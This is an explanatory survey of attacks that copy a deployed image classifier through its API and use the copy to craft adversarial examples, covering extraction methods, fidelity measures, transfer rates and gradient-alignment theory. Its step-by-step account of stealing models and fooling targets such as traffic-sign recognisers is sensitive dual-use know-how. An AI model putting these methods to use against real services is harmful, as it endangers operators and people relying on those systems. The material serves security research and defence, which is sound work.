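# Attacks Prepared on Copied AI Models

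## What it means to attack a model through a copy

Many companies offer machine-learning models as remote services. A customer sends an input through an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's answer, while the model itself stays on the company's servers. Attackers therefore cannot examine the model's internals to find inputs on which it fails. An attack through a copy gets around this obstacle. The attacker trains a local model on the service's answers until the two behave alike, searches the local model for inputs on which it fails, and then tries those inputs on the service. Researchers call the copying *model extraction* or *model stealing*, and they say that an attack *transfers* when it works on a model other than the one it was built on. The deployed model that the attacker wants to attack is the *target*, and any local model that stands in for it is a *surrogate*.

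### The three steps

A service that recognises traffic signs in photographs might use a classifier, a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". The classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. An attacker wants a photograph that any person would recognise as a stop sign but that the service labels as a speed limit. An input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong is called an *adversarial example*.

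The attacker first sends photographs to the service and stores each one with the answer it returns. Services differ in how much they return. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists settings that range from only the label of the most likely class, to confidence scores for some or all classes, to the raw numbers from which the model computes those scores. Price and the risk of detection limit the number of inputs the attacker may send, which is called the *query budget*.

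The attacker then trains a classifier on the stored pairs. The next section describes the methods, including the one by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues that later studies use as their reference point.

The attacker has this copy's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine the model's behaviour, and can use them to compute *gradients*. A gradient gives, for each pixel, how much the copy's score for a class would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score for "stop", computes the gradient again for the new image, and repeats, keeping each pixel's total change within a limit. If the search succeeds, the image crosses the copy's *decision boundary*, where the classifier switches from one answer to another. The attacker then sends the image to the service, where it works if the target's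 boundary is close enough to the copy's.

Someone who has a model's weights and gradients has *white-box* access to it, and someone who sees only its answers has *black-box* access. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) also requires white-box attackers to know the training data, and it calls attacks with partial knowledge "gray-box". Under either definition, the copy lets a black-box attacker use white-box methods. The company's logs will contain the photographs from the first step and the finished image from the last, but not the failed attempts in between, because those ran on the attacker's own machine.

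### What a thief wants and what an attacker wants

People copy models for different reasons, and the reason determines what counts as a good copy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish *theft*, where the copier wants a valuable model without paying to develop it, from *reconnaissance*, where the copier wants to prepare an attack on the original. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, a paper on detecting extraction, write the two goals as formulas. Let *f*ₜ be the target, *f*ₛ the surrogate, *x* an input and *y* its correct label:

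- Theft: maximise the probability that *f*ₛ(*x*) = *y*. This is *accuracy*.
- Reconnaissance: maximise the probability that *f*ₛ(*x*) = *f*ₜ(*x*). This is *fidelity*.

Suppose the traffic-sign service misreads faded "30" signs as "80". A thief would rather have a copy without that fault, since it makes the product worse, but an attacker wants the copy to have it, because a search for weaknesses on the copy will then find it. In practice, researchers measure fidelity on a finite set of reference inputs. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, calculate the share of these inputs on which the two models give the same answer.

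A copy's accuracy and fidelity are usually close on ordinary test images, because wherever the target is right, agreeing with it is the same as being right. The two measures can therefore differ by no more than the target's error rate. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues extracted a target with 94.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One copy, trained on 50,000 answers from the target, reached 79.86% accuracy and 81.36% fidelity. On the harder CIFAR-100, where the target's accuracy was 76.38%, the best copy reached 60.36% accuracy and 64.90% fidelity.

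The choice of inputs for the reference set matters much more. Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely an attacker could copy a model when given the exact details of its training. On a dataset of clothing pictures, with only the random elements of training left to vary, fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on images of random pixels. An attacker looking for adversarial examples should care about the 67.1% figure, because the attack will use inputs of that kind.

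A copy that matched the original on every input would remove the problem, and this is possible for small networks. The same researchers recovered the weights of networks with one hidden layer from their raw outputs. The recovered weights can still differ from the originals in scale, because multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the behaviour of the networks they studied unchanged. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell such versions apart, but this hardly matters for an attack. For larger networks, attackers mostly have to learn from examples, so the copy stays approximate.

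An approximate copy's ordinary fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with its target, can be a poor predictor of how useful it is for an attack. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) extracted a traffic-sign classifier with about 111,000 queries, using two methods of generating new images to send. The first method randomly shifted the colours of existing images. The resulting copy's class-averaged agreement with the target on test images was 62.5%, and 27.5% of the adversarial examples built on it made the target return the particular wrong class the attacker had chosen. The second method pushed images towards the copy's boundaries with randomly chosen classes. That copy's agreement was only 47.6%, which would make it less useful to someone stealing the model, but 84.8% of the examples built on it succeeded.

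Moshruba and Parsa (2026) found a similar result in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*. They ran four extraction attacks on ordinary networks and on spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. On natural test images, copies of both kinds matched their targets about equally well in most settings, but adversarial examples aimed at a chosen class worked on the spiking targets 54% less often on average. Most of the difference came from randomness in how the spiking targets encode an image. When the attacker sent each image five times and kept the most frequent label, the gap in targeted attacks closed on a set of handwritten digits, the only dataset Moshruba and Parsa tested this way.

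*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, cautions that a copy can also be highly accurate yet agree poorly with its target if the two generalise differently. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) reports that copies with similar overall scores may differ from one another on individual inputs. It covers tabular, medical and text data but leaves the transfer of adversarial examples for later study. A fidelity figure is informative about an attack only if it was measured on inputs like those the attacker will send, and measuring the attack itself is safer.

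### Copies, independent surrogates and public models

This report uses *copy* only for a surrogate trained on the target's answers. An attacker can also work locally on a model that is not a copy. An *independent surrogate* is trained for the same task without the target's answers. For example, the attacker might label photographs of traffic signs by hand, or take an existing labelled collection, and train a classifier on them. A *public model* is one that someone else has trained and released, so the attacker only has to download it.

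Copying a target model takes many queries, whereas an attacker using an independent surrogate or a public model needs none before the final attempt, so the target's operator has nothing to detect until then. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who have full access to one or more surrogates and send no queries to the target while building the attack. Copying is worth the extra queries only if it produces attacks that work more often.

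In practice the kinds overlap. An attacker may start from a public model and train it further on the target's answers, and the result counts as a copy. Or the company may have built the target from a public model, which Jagielski and colleagues note is common for image classifiers. An attacker who downloads that model already has something closely related to the target, so copying may add less.

### Why a transfer figure needs a denominator

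Suppose the attacker uses the copy to alter 1,000 photographs, and 800 of them fool the copy. The attacker discards the other 200 and sends the 800 to the target service, where 400 succeed. The *transfer rate*, the share of attacks that worked on the copy and also work on the target, is 400 out of 800, or 50%. The *attack success rate*, the share of all attempted attacks that succeed on the target, is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Readers can't reliably compare a reported figure with others unless the report says which rate it is.

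Now let the attacker repeat the exercise with an independent surrogate, on the same 1,000 photographs and with the same limit on how far a pixel may move. The numbers are again invented:

| | Copy | Independent surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fool the surrogate | 800 | 375 |
| Also fool the target | 400 | 300 |
| Transfer rate | 50% | 80% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 30% |

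Copying raised attack success by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40%. Looking only at the copy's result would overstate the benefit, because an attacker using an independent surrogate could reach 30% without sending the service anything in advance. Comparing transfer rates would wrongly suggest that copying reduced attack success, because the independent surrogate yields few attacks but most of them carry over.

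Published papers do not all use the term "transferability" in the same way. Juuti and colleagues calculate it over all their starting images, and Moshruba and Parsa calculate it over the first 1,000 test images. Both include images that did not fool the surrogate, so their figures are attack success rates in the terms used here.

The numerator also depends on the type of attack. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model returns the specific wrong class that the attacker picked. A *non-targeted* attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong class. On traffic signs, non-targeted attacks prepared on copies that Juuti and colleagues trained on only five images per class already succeeded 91% of the time, which leaves little room to distinguish a good copy from a mediocre one. Their targeted success rates varied far more.

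Altering an image can change the target's answer even when the attacker has no copy. Juuti and colleagues found that random noise changed a handwritten-digit classifier's answer for 7.5% of images, while a gradient-based attack prepared on a copy, with the same maximum size of alteration, changed it for 57.4%. Using the copy therefore accounts for at most the difference of 49.9 percentage points.

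Randomness in the target can also inflate the count of successful attacks. Moshruba and Parsa count a non-targeted attack as successful when the target's label changes, but their spiking classifier for CIFAR-10 sometimes changes its label even when the image is unaltered. When the same test images were queried repeatedly, about 19% of the labels differed from the one the classifier gave most often for that image. They acknowledge that part of its apparent vulnerability may therefore be noise.

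Comparisons between surrogates can also overstate genuine transfer because, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the choice of surrogate alone can produce high success rates under a permissive test protocol. To isolate what copying adds, an experimenter should keep the architecture, the images and the attack method fixed and change only whether the surrogate learned from the target's answers. *SoK* recommends the same kind of control for measuring how much a service's explanations add to its bare predictions. Few of the experiments in the following sections fully meet this standard.

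### How NIST and MITRE classify the attack

NIST sorts attacks on predictive models by whether they violate the system's availability, integrity or privacy. An attack through a copy falls under two of these. Training the copy is *model extraction*, which NIST classes as a privacy attack because it leaks information about the model. Using the resulting adversarial example is *evasion*, which violates integrity. NIST's evasion category includes an entry for transferability, in which an attacker trains a substitute model, builds white-box attacks on it and moves them to the target. That entry covers both substitutes trained on the target's answers and groups of models trained without querying it, so the classification alone doesn't show whether an attack involved copying.

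The catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE is finer on this point. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), which lists techniques for attacking AI systems, has an entry called Create Proxy AI Model, "proxy" being its word for a surrogate. Under it come three variants:

- training a proxy from gathered materials, such as data and architectures representative of the target;
- training a proxy by replication, that is, on answers collected from the target's API;
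- using an off-the-shelf pre-trained model.

These correspond closely to the independent surrogate, the copy and the public model. MITRE rates the first two "demonstrated" and the last only "feasible", one step lower on its maturity scale. It gives its highest rating, "realized", to other entries, including one on commercial services that resell access to AI models. Copiers can use these services to run large campaigns, but the entry covers infrastructure for copying, not later attacks prepared on the copy.

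MITRE also lists copying under two entries. *Extract AI Model* describes the same procedure as training by replication, but gives the motives as stealing intellectual property and avoiding per-query fees. Using a surrogate against the target is a separate entry, *Black-Box Transfer*, in which the attacker optimises an adversarial example on one or more proxies and relies on them being similar enough to the target for the example to work there too. An attacker with API access may also check the result on the target and use what they learn in further training. The three steps then form a loop, and copying a model becomes harder to distinguish from querying it directly for an attack.

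## How a copy is trained for use in an attack

Training a copy is ordinary supervised learning in which the target supplies the labels. Methods differ mainly in which inputs the attacker sends. Sending every possible input would give a perfect copy, but there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images of even 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) queried a target with random noise in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, but their copies failed to learn. They attributed this to the noise being unlike the inputs the target was built for.

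### Growing a training set from a few seeds

Papernot and colleagues instead start with a few realistic images and use the copy itself to make more. They assume an attacker who sees only the target's label for each input and knows neither its architecture nor its training data. To copy a classifier of handwritten digits, the attacker:

1. collects a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit;
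2. picks an architecture suited to the task, such as a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image;
3. sends the images to the target and stores the labels;
4. trains the copy on the labelled images;
5. uses the copy's gradients to make one new image from each image in the set;
6. has the target label the new images, retrains the copy from scratch on the enlarged set, and repeats.

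The fifth step is *Jacobian-based dataset augmentation*. In the notation of the previous section, with *r* counting the rounds, it is:

*S*ᵣ₊₁ = *S*ᵣ ∪ { *x* + λ · sign( *J*(*x*)[*f*ₜ(*x*)] ) : *x* in *S*ᵣ }

- *S*ᵣ is the set of images after *r* rounds. The union sign ∪ means that the old images stay in the set alongside the new ones.
- *f*ₜ(*x*) is the label that the target gave to image *x*.
- *J*(*x*) is the copy's *Jacobian*, a table in which each row holds the gradient of one class's score, with one entry per pixel. The square brackets pick out the row for the class that the target named.
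- The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1.
- λ is the step size. Papernot and colleagues mostly use 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Suppose the target labels an image "3". The attacker makes a new image by shifting pixels in the direction that raises the copy's score for "3". A pixel at, say, 0.4 goes to 0.5 if brightening it raises the score, or to 0.3 if brightening it lowers the score. The copy's output changes quickly in the direction of this new image. Papernot and colleagues reason that the copy needs more labelled examples in such directions to follow the target's boundaries.

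"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested this method on a digit classifier that the researchers had trained through MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. A copy trained on 150 seed images from a standard test set was 24.86% accurate, and six rounds of augmentation raised that to 81.20%. When the seeds were 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, the copy's accuracy rose from 18.70% to 67.00%. An attacker can therefore start without any of the target's data, but better seeds give a more accurate copy.

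The set doubles with every round, so *n* seeds require *n* · 2ʳ queries after *r* rounds. A hundred seeds need 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for only the first few rounds and then extend a fixed number of randomly chosen images per round. If the set doubles for three rounds and 400 images are extended in each later round, a hundred seeds need 3,600 queries after ten rounds.

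A second refinement reverses the sign of λ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values past black or white, and those values then have to be clipped. After nine rounds, a copy trained this way had 89.28% agreement with a neural-network target, compared with 78.01% for the basic method. Using both refinements gave 82.90% agreement, which is still higher than the basic method, and used a small fraction of the queries.

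The method needs gradients only from the copy, so the target can be a model without gradients. Neural networks trained with the basic method to copy a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar images in its training data, agreed with it on 81.83% of test images. Those trained to copy a decision tree, which applies a chain of yes-or-no rules, agreed with it on only 62.75%, perhaps because a tree's answers change abruptly.

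Papernot and colleagues designed the procedure to approximate the target's boundaries with few queries, not to make an accurate copy. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against model theft, notes that copies made this way classify much less accurately than copies made to replace the target. A less accurate copy can still work as well in an attack. On traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues trained one copy from 500 seed images and two others from 1,000. The copy trained from 500 was 60.12% accurate, compared with 71.42% for the others, but its adversarial examples fooled the target about as often as theirs or more often.

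They also conclude that the copy's architecture matters little, but their figures only partly support this. Among nine copies of a digit classifier, the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the copy with the target's own architecture did best. With larger changes to the image, the range for the other architectures narrowed to 72%–80%. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) likewise cites earlier work in which knowing the architecture raised fidelity.

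### Unrelated images, boundary images and generated images

Jacobian-based augmentation has worked only on small datasets, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). For larger models, researchers have looked for other sources of queries.

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) query the target model with natural photographs that can be unrelated to its task. The attacker might send pictures of dogs and furniture to a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier assigns each picture a probability for every sign class, and the attacker trains the copy to return the same probabilities. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which analyzes this method, points out that the attacker doesn't need to know what the target is for or what its classes mean. The method does require a large public image collection, a public pre-trained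 model to build on and, in the standard version, the full list of probabilities for each query.

Orekondy and colleagues report that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30. They also tried choosing the images by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which images are worth sending. This reduced the number of queries needed in some settings. The method is still in use, for example as one of the two extraction attacks in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*.

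*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses images close to a decision boundary to reduce the number of queries. The attacker starts with a public pre-trained model and a small set of images from the target's domain, alters the images until the current copy only just misclassifies them, and asks the target to label the results. The attacker then retrains only the last layers of the copy, keeping the public model's general visual features unchanged, and repeats the cycle with fresh images.

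Yu and colleagues use a simple case to explain why points on a class boundary are more useful than random ones. If two classes in a space of *p* dimensions meet at a flat boundary, about *p* points known to lie on it are enough to fix its position. Random points only show which side they are on, so the attacker needs many more of them. In practice the attacker can find points on the copy's boundary but not on the target's, so the benefit depends on the two boundaries already being close. Starting from a good pre-trained model should help bring them close.

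Yu and colleagues report that their method needs about 3,000 queries, compared with about 7,000 for the method of Papernot and colleagues and about 111,000 for that of Juuti and colleagues. The comparison covers models of different sizes. It also concerns theft, because Yu and colleagues judge their copies by error on a test set. The reduction in queries may therefore not carry over to copies made for attacks.

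An attacker with no images at all can generate them. In Zhou, Wu and colleagues' *DaST*, a second network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. The target labels these images and the copy trains on the answers. The two networks have opposite goals:

- The copy adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between its answers and the target's.
- The generator adjusts its weights to produce images on which that difference is large.

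On its own, the generator tends to produce images from only a few classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore give it a separate branch for each class and add a penalty when an image from, say, the "7" branch is not classified as a 7. Computing that penalty properly would require the target's gradients, so they use the copy's classification, which approximates the target's more closely as training continues.

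Generator-based methods need many queries. In a test on a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft's Azure platform, attack success levelled off only after 2 million queries when the attacker saw probabilities, and after 20 million when the attacker saw labels. *Efficient Defense* reports millions of queries for two other generator-based methods and thousands for Knockoff Nets.

The figures below come from different targets, so they show only the order of magnitude.

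| Method | What the attacker must have | Answers used | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | A few images like the target's inputs | Labels | 800 to 6,400 (digits) |
| Orekondy and colleagues | A large collection of unrelated images and a pre-trained model | Full probabilities | Tens of thousands |
| Yu and colleagues | A small set of images from the target's domain and a pre-trained model | Labels or scores | About 3,000 |
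| Zhou and colleagues | No images | Labels or full probabilities | 2 million to 20 million (digits) |

### What the target's answer reveals

A label shows only which side of the boundary an input lies on. If the target labels two photographs "stop", the attacker cannot tell that one was a clear case and the other was nearly labelled "yield". A confidence score for the winning class distinguishes them, with 99% for one and 52% for the other. A full probability vector also shows which class came second. If the second photograph gets 52% for "stop" and 45% for "yield", it is probably near a boundary with "yield".

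Training a copy on the target's probability vectors is a form of *distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs. The copy has to match the target's probabilities for all classes, so each query constrains it more than a label alone would. This is especially useful when the query images are unrelated to the target's task. If the target classifies traffic signs, its label for a photo of a dog carries little information, but its probabilities still reflect how it responds to the dog's shapes and colours.

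Zhou and colleagues trained some copies on the target's probabilities and others on its labels. On handwritten digits, the copy trained on probabilities was 97.82% accurate and the copy trained on labels was 83.95% accurate. They then used the copies to build non-targeted adversarial examples with an iterative gradient attack, which takes many small steps. Examples built with the copy trained on probabilities succeeded against the target 96.36% of the time, compared with 64.61% for the copy trained on labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the success rates were 59.71% and 28.42%.

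They also tested an independent surrogate that they trained on the same data as the target. With the same attack, it reached 85.70% on digits and 59.18% on CIFAR-10. Surrogates copied from labels alone did much worse, while those copied from probabilities did better on digits and about equally well on CIFAR-10. This baseline is demanding because few attackers will have the target's training data, but the comparison shows that a copy is not always the better surrogate.

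Training a copy on more detailed answers does not always produce stronger attacks. On the Azure classifier, the copy trained on labels produced stronger attacks than the copy trained on probabilities, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the latter overfitting a very simple target. An attacker with suitable seed images can also succeed using only labels, without millions of queries. Papernot and colleagues discarded the probabilities returned by Amazon's prediction service and kept only the top label, and their attack still worked. Hiding probabilities therefore makes copying harder but does not prevent it.

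### Why overall fidelity can mislead

A copy that agrees with its target on 95% of ordinary photographs may still not be close enough for an attack. When the two classifiers disagree about an image, with one labeling it "stop" and the other "yield", the image lies between their boundaries. An adversarial example that has only just crossed the copy's boundary may land in this gap, and then the attack fails. Most ordinary photographs are far from any boundary, so they give little information about how wide the gap is.

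Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Black Box* that a copy of an antivirus product can reproduce the product's overall behaviour while missing the small parts of a file on which its verdict depends. Copies trained only on "malicious" or "benign" verdicts agreed with the products on about 94.5% of files, but such a copy may still change its answer where the product does not, or the reverse. They attribute much of the problem to the products' use of discrete rules. An image classifier's output varies more smoothly, so a copy of one with the same agreement rate may have fewer of these mismatches.

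Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that output zero on almost every input. With nine hidden units and inputs that can take 256 values, such a network can be non-zero on at most one input in 256³, or about 16.8 million. A copy that always output zero would agree with it almost perfectly on random inputs but miss every input where the network's output is not zero. They also cite a proof that, for deep networks with random weights, a broad family of learning methods needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth to reach high fidelity. This family includes gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Real targets are trained rather than random, so these results describe the worst case rather than what an attacker should expect.

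A poor overall score can be just as misleading. The CIFAR-10 copy that Zhou and colleagues trained on probabilities was only 25.15% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Its fidelity must also have been low, unless the target was often wrong. Yet its adversarial examples worked about as well as those from the independent surrogate. In a one-step attack with alterations of equal size, the success rate was 39.63% for the copy and 39.10% for the surrogate. The rates were also close in the iterative attack, but that comparison slightly favors the copy because its alterations were about 17% larger on average.

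Success also depended on how well the copy's architecture suited the attack. Zhou and colleagues targeted VGG-16, a well-known image network. The iterative attack succeeded 93.13% of the time when the copy had the closely related VGG-13 architecture, but only 31.70% of the time when it had a different design called ResNet-18. The one-step attack from the VGG-13 copy succeeded only 6.87% of the time, so no single score for that copy would have predicted the results of both attacks.

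### Copying a target trained to resist adversarial examples

Some companies harden their models by *adversarial training*, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model to label them correctly. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, tested whether this also makes a model harder to copy. They used Knockoff Nets to copy classifiers of house numbers, sending the classifiers unrelated photographs and training the copies on the full probabilities returned.

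The hardened targets were generally easier to copy. With 15,000 queries, a copy of an ordinary target agreed with it on 57.50% of test images, while the best copy of a hardened target reached 65.83%. With 50,000 queries, the gap shrank to 84.84% versus 87.37%, and one copy of a hardened target scored slightly below the copy of the ordinary target.

Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of hardened targets resisted adversarial examples better than copies of ordinary targets, and they conclude that robustness passes to the copy. However, they explain that the examples were crafted to fool the target. Those are easier for the copy to resist than examples built on the copy itself. An attacker builds examples on the copy and uses them against the target, so this result does not show whether hardening protects the target.

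Papernot and colleagues tested that direction on digit classifiers that they hardened themselves and then copied using the labels the classifiers returned. They varied the maximum change allowed per pixel, both in the examples used for hardening and in the attack. The last three columns give the share of adversarial examples that succeeded.

| Change used in hardening | Change used in attack | Built on copy, tried on target | Built on target, tried on target | Built on copy, tried on copy |
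|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 38.54% | 10.12% | 94.91% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 71.25% | 43.29% | 99.75% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.31% | 0.91% | 93.55% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 10.30% | 29.56% | 99.48% |

These copies did not inherit the target's robustness, since more than 93% of the examples built on them fooled the copies themselves. This weakness did not always help in attacking the target. When the target had been hardened against changes of 0.3, attacks of that size built on the copies almost never fooled it.

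When the target was hardened only against changes of 0.15, attacks built on the copy succeeded more often than attacks built on the target with full access to its weights. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to *gradient masking*. The hardening had flattened the target's gradients around its training images, so a search that followed them missed nearby images that could still fool the target. The copy had learned similar boundaries without the flattening, so its gradients still pointed towards those images. Both attacks took only a single step, and a more thorough search on the target might have narrowed the difference.

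## Why an attack on the copy also works on the original

A search for an attack on a copy follows the copy's gradient. The target has different weights and therefore a different gradient, so a change that pushes an image across the copy's decision boundary may do little to the target. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived how much of the effect carries over to the target. Their derivation holds for any surrogate model, copied or not, so it also shows what a copy must reproduce to justify the queries used to build it.

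### One step and two gradients

A classifier's *loss* on an input measures how far its answer is from the correct label. The loss is low when the correct class has a high score and rises as the input moves towards another class. The attacker wants to raise the target's loss. Let:

- ℓₜ(*x*) be the target's loss on input *x*;
- *g*ₜ and *g*ₛ be the gradients of the target's and the surrogate's loss at *x*, with one entry per pixel;
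- δ be the attacker's change to the image, whose length may not exceed ε.

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and ‖*g*‖ is the length of a gradient measured the same way. Over a short distance a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so:

ℓₜ(*x* + δ) ≈ ℓₜ(*x*) + δ · *g*ₜ

The dot means multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the products. An attacker with white-box access would move along *g*ₜ itself, which raises the loss by ε‖*g*ₜ‖, the most that any change of this length can achieve. An attacker who has only a surrogate moves along the surrogate's gradient instead:

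δ = ε · *g*ₛ / ‖*g*ₛ‖

Putting this δ into the approximation gives:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · (*g*ₛ · *g*ₜ) / ‖*g*ₛ‖ = ε · ‖*g*ₜ‖ · cos θ

θ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A negative cosine means the step makes the target more confident in the correct answer. The length of the surrogate's gradient has cancelled out, so only its direction matters.

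This rise divided by the white-box rise is cos θ. If the cosine is 0.25, the surrogate attack has a quarter of the white-box effect, so the attacker needs a change four times as large to match it.

### A worked example with sixteen pixels

A hypothetical target model classifies images of four by four pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1. It adds up the sixteen values and outputs "day" if the sum is 8 or more and "night" if it is less. The attacker has a night image whose pixels sum to 7.8 and wants the model to output "day", so the sum must rise by 0.2. For a night image, the sum can serve as the loss.

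The target weights all sixteen pixels equally, so its gradient is a list of sixteen ones, with length √16 = 4. Suppose the surrogate uses only the top-left pixel. Its gradient is a one followed by fifteen zeros, with length 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 1, so the cosine is 1 / (1 × 4) = 0.25.

With white-box access, the attacker brightens all sixteen pixels by 0.0125. The sum rises by 0.2, and the change has length 0.05. With the surrogate, the attacker brightens only the top-left pixel, by 0.2. The sum again rises by 0.2, but the change has length 0.2, four times as long. Both models are linear, so the formula is exact here.

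Most attacks on images limit the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the change. The attacker then changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. Demontis and colleagues note that this slightly changes the measure of alignment, and the same steps show how. Suppose the surrogate has the right sign for pixels that make up a share *p* of the target's total sensitivity (the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries) and the wrong sign for the rest. The step then achieves *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 of the white-box rise. For example, if *p* is 62.5%, the step achieves 25% of that rise.

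A cosine of 0.25 is far better than chance. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the cosine between a random direction and the target's gradient is typically about 1/28, or 0.036, in size, and is as likely to be negative as positive. This helps explain why, in the experiment by Juuti and colleagues, random noise changed a digit classifier's answer so much less often than attacks prepared on a copy did.

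### Steep targets and unstable surrogates

The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify. One is the *size of the target's gradient*, ‖*g*ₜ‖. If the target's loss is steep, even a badly aligned step raises it considerably. The gradient's size depends only on the target, so a high success rate may reflect a fragile target more than a good copy. Developers can reduce it by *regularisation*, which penalises complicated solutions during training, for instance those with large weights. In a small network that told handwritten eights from nines, stronger regularisation reduced both the average gradient and the error rate under attack. Gradient sizes are comparable only between models of the same kind. A logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the classifiers tested on this task, but it was not the most vulnerable.

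The other factor in the formula is *gradient alignment*, or cos θ. It is the factor a copier can hope to improve, but attackers cannot measure it because that would require the target's gradient.

The third factor, the *variability of the surrogate's loss*, does not appear in the formula, which describes a single short step. Real attacks take many steps and can end up on a peak in the loss that exists only in the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues therefore include the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input across the different samples of the same kind of data on which the attacker could have trained it. Where this variance is high, the target probably does not share the peak that the attacker finds.

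To test the three factors, the researchers trained targets on 5,900 images of eights and nines and surrogates on 5,900 others. The surrogates learned from the images' original labels, without querying the target. For each type of classifier, the researchers compared a strongly regularised version with a weakly regularised one, over ten repetitions. The strongly regularised surrogates, which were simpler, had less variable losses, and their adversarial examples transferred better. Cutting the surrogates' training data to a fifth, or 1,180 images, made little difference. Where alignment was higher, the attack came closer to the error rate achieved with white-box access. However, fooling the simpler surrogates took larger and more visible alterations to the images.

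According to the formula, an attack prepared on the copy can't be stronger than the white-box attack, because a cosine can't exceed 1. In one experiment in the previous section, it was stronger because of gradient masking. The formula relies on a straight-line approximation, which fails where the target's loss is flat close to the image but rises further away.

### Transfer between different types of model

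An attacker rarely knows what type of model the target is. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured how much this matters, using independently trained models that classify handwritten digits. They first compared models of the same type, each trained on a different set of 10,000 images. More than 94% of adversarial examples made for one logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values to score each digit, also fooled another. Between neural networks, at least 49% did. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and support vector machines (which separate classes by the widest possible margin) were less vulnerable to examples made on models of their own type.

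This order fits the account by Demontis and colleagues. A logistic regression has few ways to fit the data, so two such models trained on different digits end up with similar weights and gradients. Networks have many more ways to fit the data and vary more.

Papernot and colleagues then built examples on one type of model and tried them on another. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples built on a logistic regression, which is unsurprising because both models were linear. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them, although a tree has no gradient to align with the regression's. Demontis and colleagues found a likely reason in the trees of a *random forest*, a group of decision trees that vote. One tree distinguished eights from nines by whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002, and an attack flipped its answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Almost any attack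 that changes every pixel will cross such a threshold.

The neural network was the hardest to attack with transferred examples, of which between 0.82% and 38.27% fooled it. The lowest figure is weak evidence because it comes from examples built on the decision tree, and the researchers could not make those alterations the same size as the others. The decision tree alterations averaged 1.05% by the researchers' measure, compared with 11.5% for the network, the logistic regression and the support vector machine. A vote among all five models also offered little protection, since up to 44.14% of examples fooled it.

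Transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Gradient alignment cannot explain this, since the angle between two gradients is the same whichever model is the target. The difference has to come from the other factors, such as a fragile target or an unstable surrogate. An attacker who doesn't know the target's type may therefore do better by using a simple, stable surrogate than by guessing the target's design. However, for copies of neural networks, matching the architecture clearly helped in two of the experiments in the previous section.

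### Random starting weights

A copy with the same architecture and training data as the original still starts training from random weights. In a test on clothing pictures, Jagielski and colleagues separated the sources of randomness by fixing the starting weights, the order of the training images, both or neither. They measured how often each copy agreed with the original on test images and on adversarial examples.

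| What the copy shared with the target | Agreement on test images | Agreement on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and image order | 93.7% | 73.6% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% |
| Image order only | 93.2% | 65.4% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% |

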